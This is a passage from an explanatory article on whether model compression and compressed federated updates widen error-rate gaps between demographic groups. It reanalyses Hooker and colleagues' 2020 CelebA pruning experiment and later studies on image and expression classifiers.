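# Does model compression amplify bias? The findings of Hooker et al. (2020) and the question of compressed federated updates

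## Compression, federated training and the measurement of harm to groups

Model compression reduces the number of bits needed to store or send a neural network, or a change to one. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training on examples. Big networks have millions or billions of weights, more than a phone or a slow connection can comfortably handle, so engineers compress them. They usually judge the result by its average accuracy on a test set, which compression often barely reduces.

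A model's average accuracy can hold steady while its errors increase for some groups of people. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) found that compression had this effect on a classifier of celebrity photographs. They compressed the model that makes the predictions. In federated learning, where many devices train one shared model without handing over their data, engineers also compress the updates that the devices send back during training. Amplifying bias here means widening the disparity in errors between groups. Whether compressing a finished model does this is a separate question from whether compressing the updates used to train it does, and the answers may differ.

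### Three ways to shrink a trained model

Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually those already closest to zero. Suppose one unit of a network has the weights 0.80, −0.05, 0.30 and −0.02, multiplies each by an input and adds up the results. Pruning half the weights leaves 0.80, 0, 0.30 and 0. The sparsity, or share of weights set to zero, is then 50%. If all four inputs equal 1, the sum moves only from 1.03 to 1.10. If the inputs are 0.1, 4, 0.1 and 0, the sum moves from −0.09 to 0.11 and changes sign. The damage therefore depends on the input as well as the weights.

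In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) trained a network, removed every weight below a threshold, then retrained the remaining weights to compensate. They cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and its error rate on the ImageNet photo collection went from 42.78% to 42.77%. Without retraining, the network could lose about half its weights before accuracy suffered. With repeated rounds of pruning and retraining, it could lose about eight-ninths. Recording the positions of the remaining weights added 15.6% to the file size. Other methods prune gradually during training, but they also produce a sparse network that makes the predictions.

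Quantization keeps every weight but stores it at lower precision, for example 8 bits instead of 32. Eight bits can represent 256 values, so the method spaces 256 levels evenly across the range of the weights and rounds each weight to the nearest level. A 2-bit example is easier to follow because it has only four levels. The weights −1.00, −0.23, 0.41 and 2.00 span a range of 3, so the levels are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the two middle weights both become 0. At 8 bits, the step between levels shrinks to 3/255, about 0.012, and the same two weights round to −0.235 and 0.412.

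Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, write the scheme as r = S(q − Z), where q is the stored integer, r the number it represents, S the step and Z the integer that represents zero. In the two-bit example, S and Z are both 1 and the stored integers are 0, 1, 1 and 3. One extreme weight can make all the others less precise. For example, replacing 2.00 with 20.00 makes the 8-bit step seven times larger. Jacob and colleagues found that rounding the weights after ordinary training works well for large models but causes significant accuracy losses in small ones. They therefore simulated the rounding during training so that the network would adapt to it.

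Distillation trains a small network, the student, which has its own weights, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argue that the relative probabilities of wrong answers carry information about how the teacher generalizes. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. Such small probabilities have little effect on the student's training, so Hinton and colleagues first make the distribution flatter. A network gives each class i a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities by the rule pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Invented scores of 10, 4 and 0 for car, truck and carrot give 99.7%, 0.2% and less than 0.01% at T = 1, but 70%, 21% and 9% at T = 5.

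On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 test errors, a smaller network trained in the usual way made 146, and the same small network made 74 when it also learned from the teacher's outputs. In a variant of this experiment, Hinton and colleagues withheld every picture of a 3 from the student's training. The student then made 206 errors on the 10,000 test images, or about 2%, but 133 of them were on the 1,010 threes, so its error rate was 13% on threes and under 1% on the other digits. Raising a single number, the student's built-in tendency to answer "3", reduced the errors on threes to 14. Few training sets leave out a group of people altogether, but a low average error rate can hide a high rate for a neglected group in the same way.

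Engineers often combine the three methods. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the example of distilling a network and then quantizing it, and warns that the order matters because each step changes the range of functions the network can represent. A finding about one method or sequence of methods is therefore weak evidence about another.

### One round of federated averaging

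Ordinary training gathers all the data in one place. Federated learning leaves the data where they arose and moves the model instead. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the name and described the basic algorithm, federated averaging. The participants are called clients. They may be millions of phones or a handful of institutions; the European Union's *Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing on data protection, cites a brain-tumour project for which no single site held enough data. A server coordinates the work in rounds:

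1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current weights of the shared model.
2. Each client trains that model on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Each client sends back an update, the difference between the weights it finished with and the weights it received.
4. The server averages the updates, counting each client in proportion to its number of training examples, and adds the average to the shared model.

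In the original algorithm, clients return their new weights rather than the difference, but the result is the same because the server can subtract the weights it sent out. Suppose that one weight of the shared model is 0.50. A client with 100 examples trains it up to 0.60, and a client with 300 examples trains it down to 0.40. The updates are +0.10 and −0.10. Their average, weighted by number of examples, is −0.05, so the new shared value is 0.45, which is closer to the larger client's value.

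Federated training already favours some people over others without compression. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways this happens. Weighting by examples favours heavy users of an app. Closing a round once enough clients have reported will favour fast phones and good connections, which tend to go with higher income. Training only while phones are charging may over-represent people with particular working hours. A fair test of compression has to compare a compressed run with an uncompressed federated run that has all the same faults, because otherwise disparities caused by client selection would be attributed to compression.

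The main argument for compressing updates is that it saves bandwidth. McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less. One of their image models has 1,663,370 weights, so an update takes about 6.7 megabytes at 32 bits per weight and about 1.7 at 8 bits. Avent and colleagues give 50 to 5,000 phones per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds as typical, so the saving is repeated many times. They also credit model compression with broadening the range of devices that could take part. If the added devices belong to people whom the training data would otherwise miss, compression could narrow a disparity.

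Two uses of compression in this process matter here. In step 3, the client can compress its update by rounding the entries or leaving some of them out. The shared model can stay at full precision throughout, and further rounds of training follow. After the last round, an engineer may prune, quantize or distil the finished model for use on a device. (The server can also compress the model it sends out in step 1, but Avent and colleagues treat that as a separate objective.) To test the effect of compressing a finished model, the basic method is to compare its errors before and after compression. To test the effect of compressing updates, a researcher has to train at least twice, once with compressed updates and once without, and compare the resulting models.

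### Error rates by group

A group, here, is a set of people who share an attribute such as sex, age or skin tone; an intersectional group shares two or more, as young men do. For a classifier that answers yes or no, a group's error rate is the share of its members' examples that the classifier labels wrongly. This figure mixes two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of true negatives that the classifier labels positive, and the false negative rate is the share of true positives that it labels negative. In the notation of Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, with A for the group, Y for the true label and Ŷ for the prediction:

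- false positive rate of group a = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0)
- false negative rate of group a = Pr(Ŷ = 0 | A = a, Y = 1)

A group's overall error rate is the average of its false positive and false negative rates, weighted by its shares of actual negatives and actual positives. It can therefore differ between groups even when both of those rates are the same. For example, if a group of 1,000 people has 100 actual positives, and a classifier mislabels 18 of the 900 negatives and 30 of the 100 positives, the false positive rate is 2%, the false negative rate is 30% and the error rate is 4.8%. If a second group of 1,000 has only 50 actual positives, and the classifier mislabels 19 of the 950 negatives and 15 of the 50 positives, the false positive and false negative rates are the same as in the first group, but the error rate is 3.4%.

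The second group's false negative rate is also less stable. It is calculated from 50 people, so one more mistake raises it by two percentage points, compared with one point in the first group. This problem is worst for intersectional groups and groups that are rare within one label, which are often the groups of most interest.

Whether false positives or false negatives matter more depends on the use. Under the "equalized odds" standard of Hardt and colleagues, a classifier is fair when both error rates match across groups. They also propose a weaker standard for cases such as lending, where it may be enough that people who would repay have an equal chance of getting the loan. The two kinds of error can have different causes. *FRTE Demographics*, a running set of face recognition tests by NIST, the US standards agency, attributes many failures to match two photos of one person to poor photography,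 such as under-exposure of dark skin. False matches between different people vary by group even when the images are good, and under-representation in the training data can be a reason. A single error rate that combines both kinds would hide such a difference.

### Absolute gaps and relative changes

Even with the right error rate, there is more than one way to compare groups before and after compression, and the conclusion can depend on which one is used. The figures below are invented.

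| | Error before | Error after | Absolute rise | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 50% |
| Group B | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 20% |

Compression raised group A's error rate from 2% to 3% and group B's from 10% to 12%, so A had the larger relative increase and B the larger absolute one. Compression therefore amplified bias if bias is measured by the gap between the two error rates, which widened from 8 points to 9, but reduced it if bias is measured by the ratio of B's error rate to A's, which fell from 5 to 4.

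Epidemiologists know this problem well. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, worked out when the two measures disagree. If both groups' rates rise, the gap widens whenever the worse-off group's rate rises by more points, but the ratio widens only if that group's rate also rises by a larger proportion. In the example, any rise for group B between 1 and 5 points would widen the gap and lower the ratio. When they let both rates grow by random amounts from a starting ratio of five to one, the ratio rose in only about 56% of the cases in which the gap had widened. They also cite a real case in which the measures disagreed as both rates fell. Between 1950 and 1988, the gap between Black and white infant mortality in the United States shrank from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, while the relative disparity grew.

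*Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* points out a further weakness of relative measures: for any yes-or-no outcome, they depend on whether one counts its presence or its absence. If one counts correct answers instead of errors in the table above, group A's accuracy falls from 98% to 97%, a relative loss of 1.0%, and group B's falls from 90% to 88%, a relative loss of 2.2%, so B now has the larger relative change. The absolute changes are 1 and 2 percentage points either way.

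Absolute and relative changes are useful for different purposes. The absolute rise shows how many more people are affected. With 100,000 people in each group, compression adds 1,000 errors in A and 2,000 in B. The relative change better reveals a sharp deterioration in a group that the model used to serve well, which can look trivial when reported as a difference of a percentage point or two. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* notes that reviews usually recommend reporting both, but that many studies still report only relative figures. NIST ranks face recognition algorithms partly by the ratio of the worst group's false match rate to the best group's, but it prints both rates next to the ratio, so readers can calculate the difference. Hooker and colleagues likewise published the error rates behind their relative changes, so readers can check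 their conclusion on both scales.

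## What Hooker and colleagues measured in 2020

A year before the experiment on celebrity photographs, Hooker and a partly different team found that pruning damages some classes and images far more than others. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) asked how a network could lose most of its weights but little of its accuracy. They tested mainly on ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes. In a 2021 lecture, *Model Deployment Beyond Test Set Accuracy*, Hooker gives the ImageNet accuracy as 76.70% without pruning and 76.20% at 50% sparsity. That loss could be spread evenly over the classes or concentrated in a few.

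Hooker and colleagues trained many networks at each level of sparsity and compared each class's change in accuracy with the average change. If accuracy falls by 3 points overall, a class that falls by 10 has done 7 points worse than expected, and a class that falls by 1 has done 2 points better. At 90% sparsity, the change in accuracy differed from the average by a statistically significant amount for 582 of the 1,000 classes. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would flag about 50. More classes did better than the average than did worse, but the shortfalls were bigger.

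The team also looked for the individual images that pruning affects, called pruning identified exemplars (PIEs). An image is a PIE if the most common answer among the pruned networks differs from the most common answer among the unpruned ones. Both pruned and unpruned networks did badly on PIEs, and removing these images from the test set raised the accuracy of both. In a small study, 85 participants judged that more than half of the ImageNet PIEs either had a wrong label or showed several objects. This makes the harm from pruning hard to assess. If a photograph labeled "church" shows both a church and a street lamp, a pruned network that switches its answer to "street lamp" is marked wrong even though the photograph does show a street lamp.

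Hooker says in the lecture that attributes rare in the training photographs of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, appeared among the PIEs more often than their share of those photographs would suggest. This was more worrying because some rare attributes identify groups of people. The 2020 paper tested whether pruning was harming those groups.

### The hair-colour experiment

Every CelebA photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels. Hooker and colleagues trained a network to predict one of them, blond hair, and compared its errors across two others, "Male" and "Young". In this section, "women" means people without the "Male" label, and "older people" means those without the "Young" label. A false positive is a non-blond person the network classifies as blond, and a false negative is a blond person it classifies as non-blond.

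Hooker and colleagues chose CelebA partly because hair colour and sex are strongly correlated in it. The counts below come from *ExMap* (2024), a paper on classifiers that rely on misleading cues.

| | Training photographs | Share of training set | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
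| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.85% | 180 |

In the training set, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a network can do well on men by almost always answering "not blond". Answering "not blond" for everyone would be correct on 86.7% of the test photographs, so an accuracy above 90% is less impressive than it looks.

Hooker and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier with 18 layers, for 10,000 steps on batches of 256 photographs, or about 16 passes over the training set. They pruned it every 500 steps from step 1,000 to step 9,000, which gave the remaining weights time to adapt. The final sparsity was 30%, 50%, 70%, 90%, 95% or 99%. A limited search had suggested that this schedule did the least damage to accuracy, so careless pruning does not explain the results.

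Hooker and colleagues pruned their models during training, so the pruned and uncompressed models came from separate training runs. Training involves random choices, so two runs differ somewhat even with identical settings. They therefore trained 30 models at every level of compression. Their error rates by group are averages over 10 models.

They also tested two kinds of quantization, both applied after training. Hybrid quantization stores the weights at 8 bits and calculates the range of the network's intermediate values as the network runs. Fixed-point quantization uses 8-bit integers throughout, so it needs sample inputs to set those ranges in advance. They used the first 100 training photographs as these inputs.

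Average accuracy on the test set was 94.73% without compression, 94.07% at 90% sparsity, 93.39% at 95% and 90.98% at 99%. (These figures come from the revised version of the paper. The first version's accuracy column was about a percentage point too high for the heavily pruned models.) Accuracy was 94.65% with both kinds of quantization. At 95% sparsity, the error rate rose from 5.27% to 6.61%, so the models made about a quarter more mistakes than they did without compression.

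### Errors by sex and age at 95% sparsity

Hooker and colleagues highlight the change in false positives. At 95% sparsity, the false positive rate rose by 49.54% among men, from 0.93% to 1.39%, and by 6.32% among women, from 4.12% to 4.39%. The men's rate rose more in both relative and absolute terms, but it started much lower. The pruned models still mistook non-blond women for blond about three times as often as they did non-blond men.

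The table below gives the absolute rates from the paper's appendix. Each cell shows the rate without compression, followed by the rate at 95% sparsity.

| | Error rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.30% → 6.61% | 2.73% → 3.08% | 22.03% → 29.57% |
| Men | 2.37% → 2.95% | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.65% → 67.92% |
| Women | 7.15% → 8.92% | 4.12% → 4.39% | 19.09% → 26.78% |
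| Young people | 5.17% → 6.23% | 2.59% → 2.67% | 21.35% → 28.57% |
| Older people | 5.73% → 7.78% | 3.18% → 4.32% | 24.47% → 33.13% |
| Young men | 2.28% → 2.47% | 0.81% → 0.86% | 60.45% → 66.02% |
| Older men | 2.50% → 3.73% | 1.12% → 2.25% | 66.87% → 71.53% |

Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives the absolute gaps, in percentage points:

| | Error rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
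|---|---|---|---|
| Between older and young people | 0.56 → 1.55 | 0.59 → 1.65 | 3.12 → 4.56 |
| Between women and men | 4.78 → 5.97 | 3.19 → 3.00 | 43.56 → 41.14 |

The evidence for bias amplification by age is consistent. Older people already had higher rates of overall error, false positives and false negatives, and all three gaps widened after compression. The gaps in overall error and false positives nearly tripled. The ratios between the groups' rates also rose, although the ratio for false negatives barely changed (from 1.15 to 1.16).

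The results by sex are mixed. The gap in overall error widened by 1.2 points, to the disadvantage of women, while the ratio stayed at about 3.0. The gap in false positive rates narrowed slightly, and the ratio fell from 4.4 to 3.2, because the rate rose more among men, who had the lower rate. The paper's main example of amplified bias, the 49.54% rise in false positives among men, therefore reduced the disparity between the sexes. The gap in false negatives, where men are much worse off, narrowed too.

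The gaps between the sexes narrowed too little to count as an improvement. The tables give no standard errors, and the men's false negative rate is based on only 180 test photographs, so 2.4 points is about four photographs. Averaging over 10 models reduces the random variation between training runs, but not the variation that comes from which 180 photographs are in the test set. The safest reading is that this experiment gives no sign that pruning widened the gaps in false positives or false negatives.

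Rates also don't show how many people each change affects. Multiplying the rates by the numbers of test photographs suggests that the average pruned model made about 262 more mistakes than the average uncompressed one. In about 191 of these, the model labelled a blond woman non-blond. Another 35 involved non-blond men, 27 non-blond women and 9 blond men. Blond women therefore account for nearly three-quarters of the additional errors but only an eighth of the test set. The large relative rise in men's false positives corresponds to 35 more errors across 7,535 photographs of non-blond men.

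Nearly all of those 35 were older men. The false positive rate of older men doubled, from 1.12% to 2.25%, while that of young men hardly changed. It is therefore misleading to describe the group affected by pruning here as "men". A comparison by sex alone would have missed the difference between older and young men, which is a good reason to check intersectional groups.

The same check isn't possible for women, because the paper's columns for young women and older women exactly repeat the figures for all young people and all older people. This must be a mistake. If young women had the same 5.17% error rate as young people overall, young men would have it too, but their rate was 2.28%.

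The other published figures allow a rough estimate of the error rates for young and older women. The overall error rate is an average of the rates for young and older people, weighted by their shares of the test photographs, so the three published rates imply that about a quarter of the photographs show older people. The same calculation for men suggests that nearly four in ten photographs of men show older men. Subtracting the men's errors from the totals gives older women an error rate of around 11% before pruning and 14% after it, compared with about 6.5% and 8% for young women. Rounding in the published rates makes these estimates imprecise, by perhaps a percentage point for older women. Even so, older women probably had the highest error rate before pruning and the largest rise in percentage points, which may be the strongest case of bias amplification in the experiment, though the faulty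 columns obscure it.

Hooker and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent across pruning and quantization, but their tables contain no error rates by group for the quantized models. Overall accuracy fell by 0.08 points with quantization, a net increase of about 16 mistakes in nearly 20,000 photographs. Accuracy could still have risen for one group and fallen for another by larger amounts, which can't be checked without group error rates. The finding of amplified bias, in the sense of a wider gap in error rates, is therefore based only on the pruned models.

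Hooker and colleagues also report absolute rates for only one level of sparsity. For the others, they graph relative change, and they conclude from these graphs that under-represented groups fared worse at every level and that heavier pruning compounded the effect. Relative changes alone are not enough to determine whether the gaps widened at those levels.

### Does scarcity explain the pattern?

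Hooker and colleagues link the rise in men's false positives to the training data, in which 14% of the photographs show blond women and 0.85% show blond men. They write that compression "cannibalizes performance on low-frequency attributes" to preserve overall performance. This explanation is appealing because a network with fewer usable weights might keep only the patterns that apply to many examples.

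Only non-blond people can be false positives, and non-blond men are 41% of the training set, nearly three times as numerous as blond women. If pruning mainly hurts blond men, the damage should appear in the men's false negative rate, which rose by 5.3 points, from 62.65% to 67.92%. The false negative rate for women rose more, by 7.7 points, although blond women are more than sixteen times as numerous as blond men in the training set.

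Pruning harmed blond men more than blond women if harm is measured by the relative fall in correct answers, but not if it is measured by the relative rise in errors. Correct answers fell by about 14% for blond men and about 10% for blond women, while errors rose by 8.41% and 40.30% respectively. The measures disagree because the uncompressed models already mislabelled 63% of blond men, which left only 37% for pruning to harm. The difference between 14% and 10% is weak support for a general rule that scarcity goes with greater harm, because the 14% corresponds to nine or ten photographs.

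Pruning does not seem to have made the models rely more on sex to judge hair colour, which is a second way scarcity might have mattered. Blond men are so rare that a network can learn to treat being male as evidence against being blond. If pruning had strengthened this shortcut, the pruned models should have labelled men blond less often. Instead, the published rates imply that the average number of men labelled blond rose from about 137 to 162, while the number of women labelled blond fell from about 2,410 to 2,245. If anything, the pruned models' answers depended a little less on sex. That fits the slight narrowing of the gaps between men and women in both kinds of error, though with differences this small the match may be a coincidence.

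Grey hair may explain why the new false positives are concentrated among older men. Grey or white hair can look blond, especially in bright light, and a heavily pruned network may be worse at telling them apart. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, reports that 85% of the 6,896 grey-haired people in CelebA's training photographs are male. Hooker and colleagues did not break the false positives down by hair colour, so this is a guess, but anyone with the models could check it quickly.

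If the guess is right, the scarcity explanation would be partly correct. Grey-haired men are under 4% of the training photographs, so they are an uncommon kind of non-blond man even though non-blond men are common. The scarcity that matters would then be that of a visual type, which may not match any group that a fairness audit would examine. Other researchers have since proposed explanations based on how training weighs errors on different groups.

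### Finding affected images without group labels

Comparing error rates between groups requires knowing who belongs to which group. Many organisations lack this information because labelling is expensive and recording people's race or sex raises privacy concerns. Hooker and colleagues proposed a method that needs no group labels. It identifies examples on which a population of compressed models and a population of uncompressed models predict differently, called compression identified exemplars (CIEs). CIEs extend the PIEs of 2019 to other kinds of compression.

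The paper defines two versions. For the first, write M₀(x) for the label that the uncompressed models most often give to image x, and Mₜ(x) for the label most common among models compressed to level t. The image is a modal CIE at that level if

M₀(x) ≠ Mₜ(x).

The second version is a score. Let bᵢ be the number of uncompressed models that give image x the label i, and vᵢ the number of compressed models that do so. The taxicab distance is

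d(x) = Σᵢ |bᵢ − vᵢ|.

Here are three invented images, with 30 models in each population:

| | Uncompressed models (blond / not blond) | Compressed models (blond / not blond) | Modal CIE? | Taxicab distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 16 / 14 | 14 / 16 | Yes | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Image 2 | 30 / 0 | 16 / 14 | No | 14 + 14 = 28 |
| Image 3 | 27 / 3 | 6 / 24 | Yes | 21 + 21 = 42 |

The modal rule flags image 1, where the vote shifted by only two models, and misses image 2, where compression turned a unanimous vote into a near tie. The taxicab distance more sensibly ranks image 2 higher. It also lets an auditor choose how many images to inspect, for example the top 1%. Hooker and colleagues considered a third measure, the weighted Jaccard distance, and proved that it always ranks images in the same order as the taxicab distance, d. With N models in each population, it equals 2d/(2N + d), which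 increases with d.

An auditor would rank the unlabelled photographs by taxicab distance and ask someone who knows the application to look through those at the top. In a test set the size of CelebA's, the top 1% is about 200 photographs. The reviewer might notice that many show older women, and could then pay for age and sex labels on a larger sample to measure the error rates properly. Because the ranking uses no attribute labels, it could also reveal a combination of attributes that nobody had thought to check.

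Hooker and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that CIEs are worth inspecting. The first is that models classify them poorly. Uncompressed models were right on almost 95% of test photographs but only about half of the modal CIEs, and models at 99% sparsity were right on about 40% of the modal CIEs. But much of this follows from the definition of a modal CIE. When there are only two possible labels and the two populations of models have different most common labels for an image, one of those labels must be wrong. At least half of the models in one population are therefore wrong about that image, and at least half of those in the other are right. The average accuracy of the two populations on modal CIEs must therefore lie between 25% and 75%, whatever the images look like.

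The second piece of evidence is more informative. Hooker and colleagues found that attributes rare in CelebA's training set were over-represented among the images with the highest taxicab distances for a pruned model. An auditor without labels who reviewed those images would therefore have seen people with rare attributes more often than in a random sample.

Even this does not establish that compression harms those people in particular. Uncompressed models already tend to disagree about unusual images, so a small change can alter the majority prediction. Training another 30 uncompressed models might well change the majority for Image 1 in the table. A control comparing two uncompressed populations would show how many images change majority without compression. The paper compares only compressed populations with uncompressed ones, so the share of modal CIEs that compression itself causes is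 unknown. The method also requires dozens of training runs, and it finds nothing in training data that every model has learned perfectly, because the models do not disagree there.

Another problem is that the revised paper reports 5,057 modal CIEs at 95% sparsity, more than the error rates allow if the count refers to the test set. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 19,962 test photographs for CelebA, so about a quarter of them would have changed their majority label. The average uncompressed model made about 1,052 mistakes on the test set and the average model at 95% sparsity about 1,319, for a total of 2,371. Each modal CIE requires at least half the models in one population to be wrong, so even if every mistake fell on a modal CIE, there could be no more than twice that total, or about 4,740. The true number would be far lower, because both populations get many of the same photographs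 wrong.

The 5,057 images must therefore include some from outside the test set. The validation set, with 19,867 photographs, is no bigger than the test set, so the same limit would apply if error rates there are similar. The count would be a plausible 3.1% of the 162,770 training photographs, or 2.5% of the full collection of 202,599. Hooker and colleagues discuss computing CIEs on training data, and their chart of rare attributes uses shares of the training set. But they describe accuracy on CIEs as test-set performance and do not state which photographs they counted. They seem most likely to have counted CIEs in the training set or the full collection. If so, the accuracy on CIEs and the number of CIEs may refer to different images, and it would be unwise to combine the two figures. The comparison of error rates between groups does not depend on the count.

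### One task, one dataset, one architecture

The experiment is strongest as a test of cause and effect. The pruned and uncompressed models had the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs for the same number of steps, so the data cannot explain why the age gap was wider in the pruned models. In her lecture, Hooker uses this kind of result to argue that algorithmic bias is not purely a data problem, because engineers' choices can increase or reduce the harm caused by skewed data. The error rates for older people in CelebA support her argument.

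The study doesn't establish how often this happens elsewhere. Training 30 models at each level guards against a fluke in one training run, but all of the models learned the same task from the same photographs. The researchers chose this dataset and task because hair colour and sex are so closely linked in it. That is a sensible way to find out whether an effect exists, but it makes the effect's size a poor guide to tasks where the label and the group are less closely linked.

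CelebA's labels also limit the result. The dataset reduces sex and age to one yes-or-no label each, and its 40 attributes, as listed by TensorFlow, include subjective ones such as "Attractive". The experiment did not compare skin tones, although much of the concern about face analysis is about darker-skinned people. Such tests are easier with newer collections such as *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for fairness in computer vision, which has labels for ten skin tones, perceived age group and gender presentation, including a non-binary category.

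Hooker and colleagues' classifier decided whether the person in a photograph was blond. This is different from face recognition, which means matching photographs of the same person, although *Smaller Models, Bigger Biases*, a news summary of the paper, has a subtitle about "compressed face recognition models". A face recognition system may make similar errors after pruning, but the experiment did not test one.

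The choice of network matters for similar reasons. A ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity has few weights left. A larger network at the same sparsity has more, and might lose less accuracy on unusual faces, while a smaller one might show wider gaps at 50%. The sparsity at which the gaps begin to widen could therefore vary considerably between networks, and testing a single architecture cannot show how. Other researchers have since repeated the CelebA test with different networks and compression methods, and tried it on other kinds of data.

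## Later experiments on image and speech classifiers

In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh used the same photographs and network as Hooker and colleagues. They removed 90% of the network's weights without lowering its accuracy or increasing its bias much, but bias grew when they pruned further. In some experiments on facial expressions, speech and skin disease, removing 50% of the weights doubled the gap between groups, while in others the gap did not widen even at 80%. Differences in retraining and in the choice of measure probably explain much of this variation.

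### CelebA with longer training and a different pruning rule

Hooker and colleagues removed the same share of weights from every layer. Iofinova and colleagues ranked all the weights together and removed the smallest, so layers with many small weights lost more. They trained for 100 passes over the data instead of about 16, and most of their networks predicted all 40 CelebA attributes at once. They repeated each run with five random seeds.

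Iofinova and colleagues' main measure of bias compares a model's answers with the true labels. Suppose men are 80% of the people CelebA labels as having a big nose, but 84% of the people the model labels that way. The model has then exaggerated the link between being male and having a big nose by 4 percentage points. They call this score "bias amplification", but uncompressed models have one too, so "exaggeration score" is clearer here. The table gives averages over the attributes, with exaggeration scores in percentage points.

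| Sparsity | Accuracy | Exaggeration by sex | Exaggeration by age | Uncertain predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.4% | 1.7 | 0.6 | 14% |
| 80% | 90.8% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 17% |
| 90% | 91.0% | 2.1 | 0.7 | 19% |
| 95% | 91.3% | 2.4 | 0.9 | 21% |
| 98% | 91.5% | 2.9 | 0.8 | 24% |
| 99% | 91.5% | 3.4 | 1.0 | 26% |
| 99.5% | 91.1% | 4.0 | 1.5 | 28% |

Iofinova and colleagues describe the rise in exaggeration as slight between 90% and 95% sparsity and more pronounced after that. At 95%, the score by sex was already about 40% above its starting value, although the difference was only 0.7 points. The score for pale skin stayed below 0.1 points throughout.

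These scores do not directly contradict the 2020 result, because they do not measure error rates. A model can make many more mistakes on one group and keep the same exaggeration score if the mix of people it labels positive stays the same. Hooker and colleagues' published rates imply that their models' exaggeration score by sex fell from about 1.4 points to almost zero at 95% sparsity, even though the error rate rose by more points for women than for men.

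The closest match to the 2020 experiment is a set of networks that each predicted one attribute, including blond hair. Pruning barely changed their exaggeration scores by sex, which were already high. For "oval face", the score was about 15 points when the network learned only that attribute and 4 when it learned all 40. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that learning many attributes makes a network keep a wide range of visual features, so it relies less on sex as a shortcut, and that heavy pruning destroys this variety. Training on only two attributes, such as "big nose" and "male", did not have the same benefit.

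Pruning gave similar results whether it began during training or afterwards. In the main experiments, it began after the tenth pass. In a second version, the researchers gradually pruned a fully trained network while continuing to train it. Exaggeration still increased with sparsity, though the scores at 80% and 90% sparsity were slightly lower than in the main experiments. The remaining weights could adapt in both versions, so the results don't show what happens when an engineer prunes a finished model and uses it without retraining.

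A ResNet-50, with about twice as many weights, behaved much like the ResNet-18. MobileNetV1, a network designed to be small, showed the same trends at slightly lower sparsities. Cropping also affected the results. The standard CelebA photographs are cropped so tightly that neckties are often out of view, so a network must rely on other cues. At 99.5% sparsity, the exaggeration score for neckties was 8.7 points on these photographs and 3.1 points on uncropped ones.

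### Uncertain predictions and two countermeasures

Iofinova and colleagues count a prediction as uncertain if the network gives it a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The share of uncertain predictions doubled between the uncompressed network and the one at 99.5% sparsity, and exaggeration rose with it. The uncompressed networks' predictions were also unusually uncertain for compression identified exemplars (CIEs), the images whose most common label changes after compression. This supports the suspicion that many CIEs are borderline cases.

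Heavily pruned networks also predicted the less common value of an attribute too rarely. On average, the uncompressed network predicted it 90% as often as it occurred, and the network at 99.5% sparsity only 81% as often. This could increase exaggeration if the remaining positive predictions mostly fit the stereotype.

The first countermeasure corrects this shortfall. A network's output normally counts as "yes" when the probability exceeds 0.5. Iofinova and colleagues instead chose a cut-off for each attribute that made the number of "yes" outputs match the true number on a separate set of photographs. They used the same cut-off for everyone, so the method needs no group labels. It reduced exaggeration at every sparsity and nearly eliminated it at sparsities up to 90%.

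The other countermeasure replaces the compressed network's predictions on the examples where the uncompressed network is least certain. At 99.5% sparsity, replacing the most uncertain 5% with correct labels lowered the average exaggeration score by 23%, and replacing 10% lowered it by 35%. Replacing a random 10% should lower the score by only about 10%, since correct labels contain no exaggeration, so the uncertain examples contributed disproportionately. Using the uncompressed network's answers instead of correct labels also helped at very high sparsity. Either way, someone must prepare the replacements in advance, which is possible for a fixed collection of images but not for new photographs on a phone.

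### Facial expressions

In *The Effect of Model Compression on Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, Stoychev and Gunes (2022) obtained opposite results on two face datasets. They trained small networks to recognize emotions, then tested pruning, 8-bit quantization and weight clustering, which stores one shared value for each cluster of similar weights.

The first collection, CK+, contains expressions recorded in a laboratory. The uncompressed model correctly classified 67.1% of images of women and 69.4% of images of men, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. Pruning widened the gap to 15.6 points at 10% sparsity, 6.2 at 40% and 11.2 at 50%. Clustering widened it to between 12 and 20 points, except with only four clusters, when accuracy collapsed for both sexes. Quantization left every figure unchanged.

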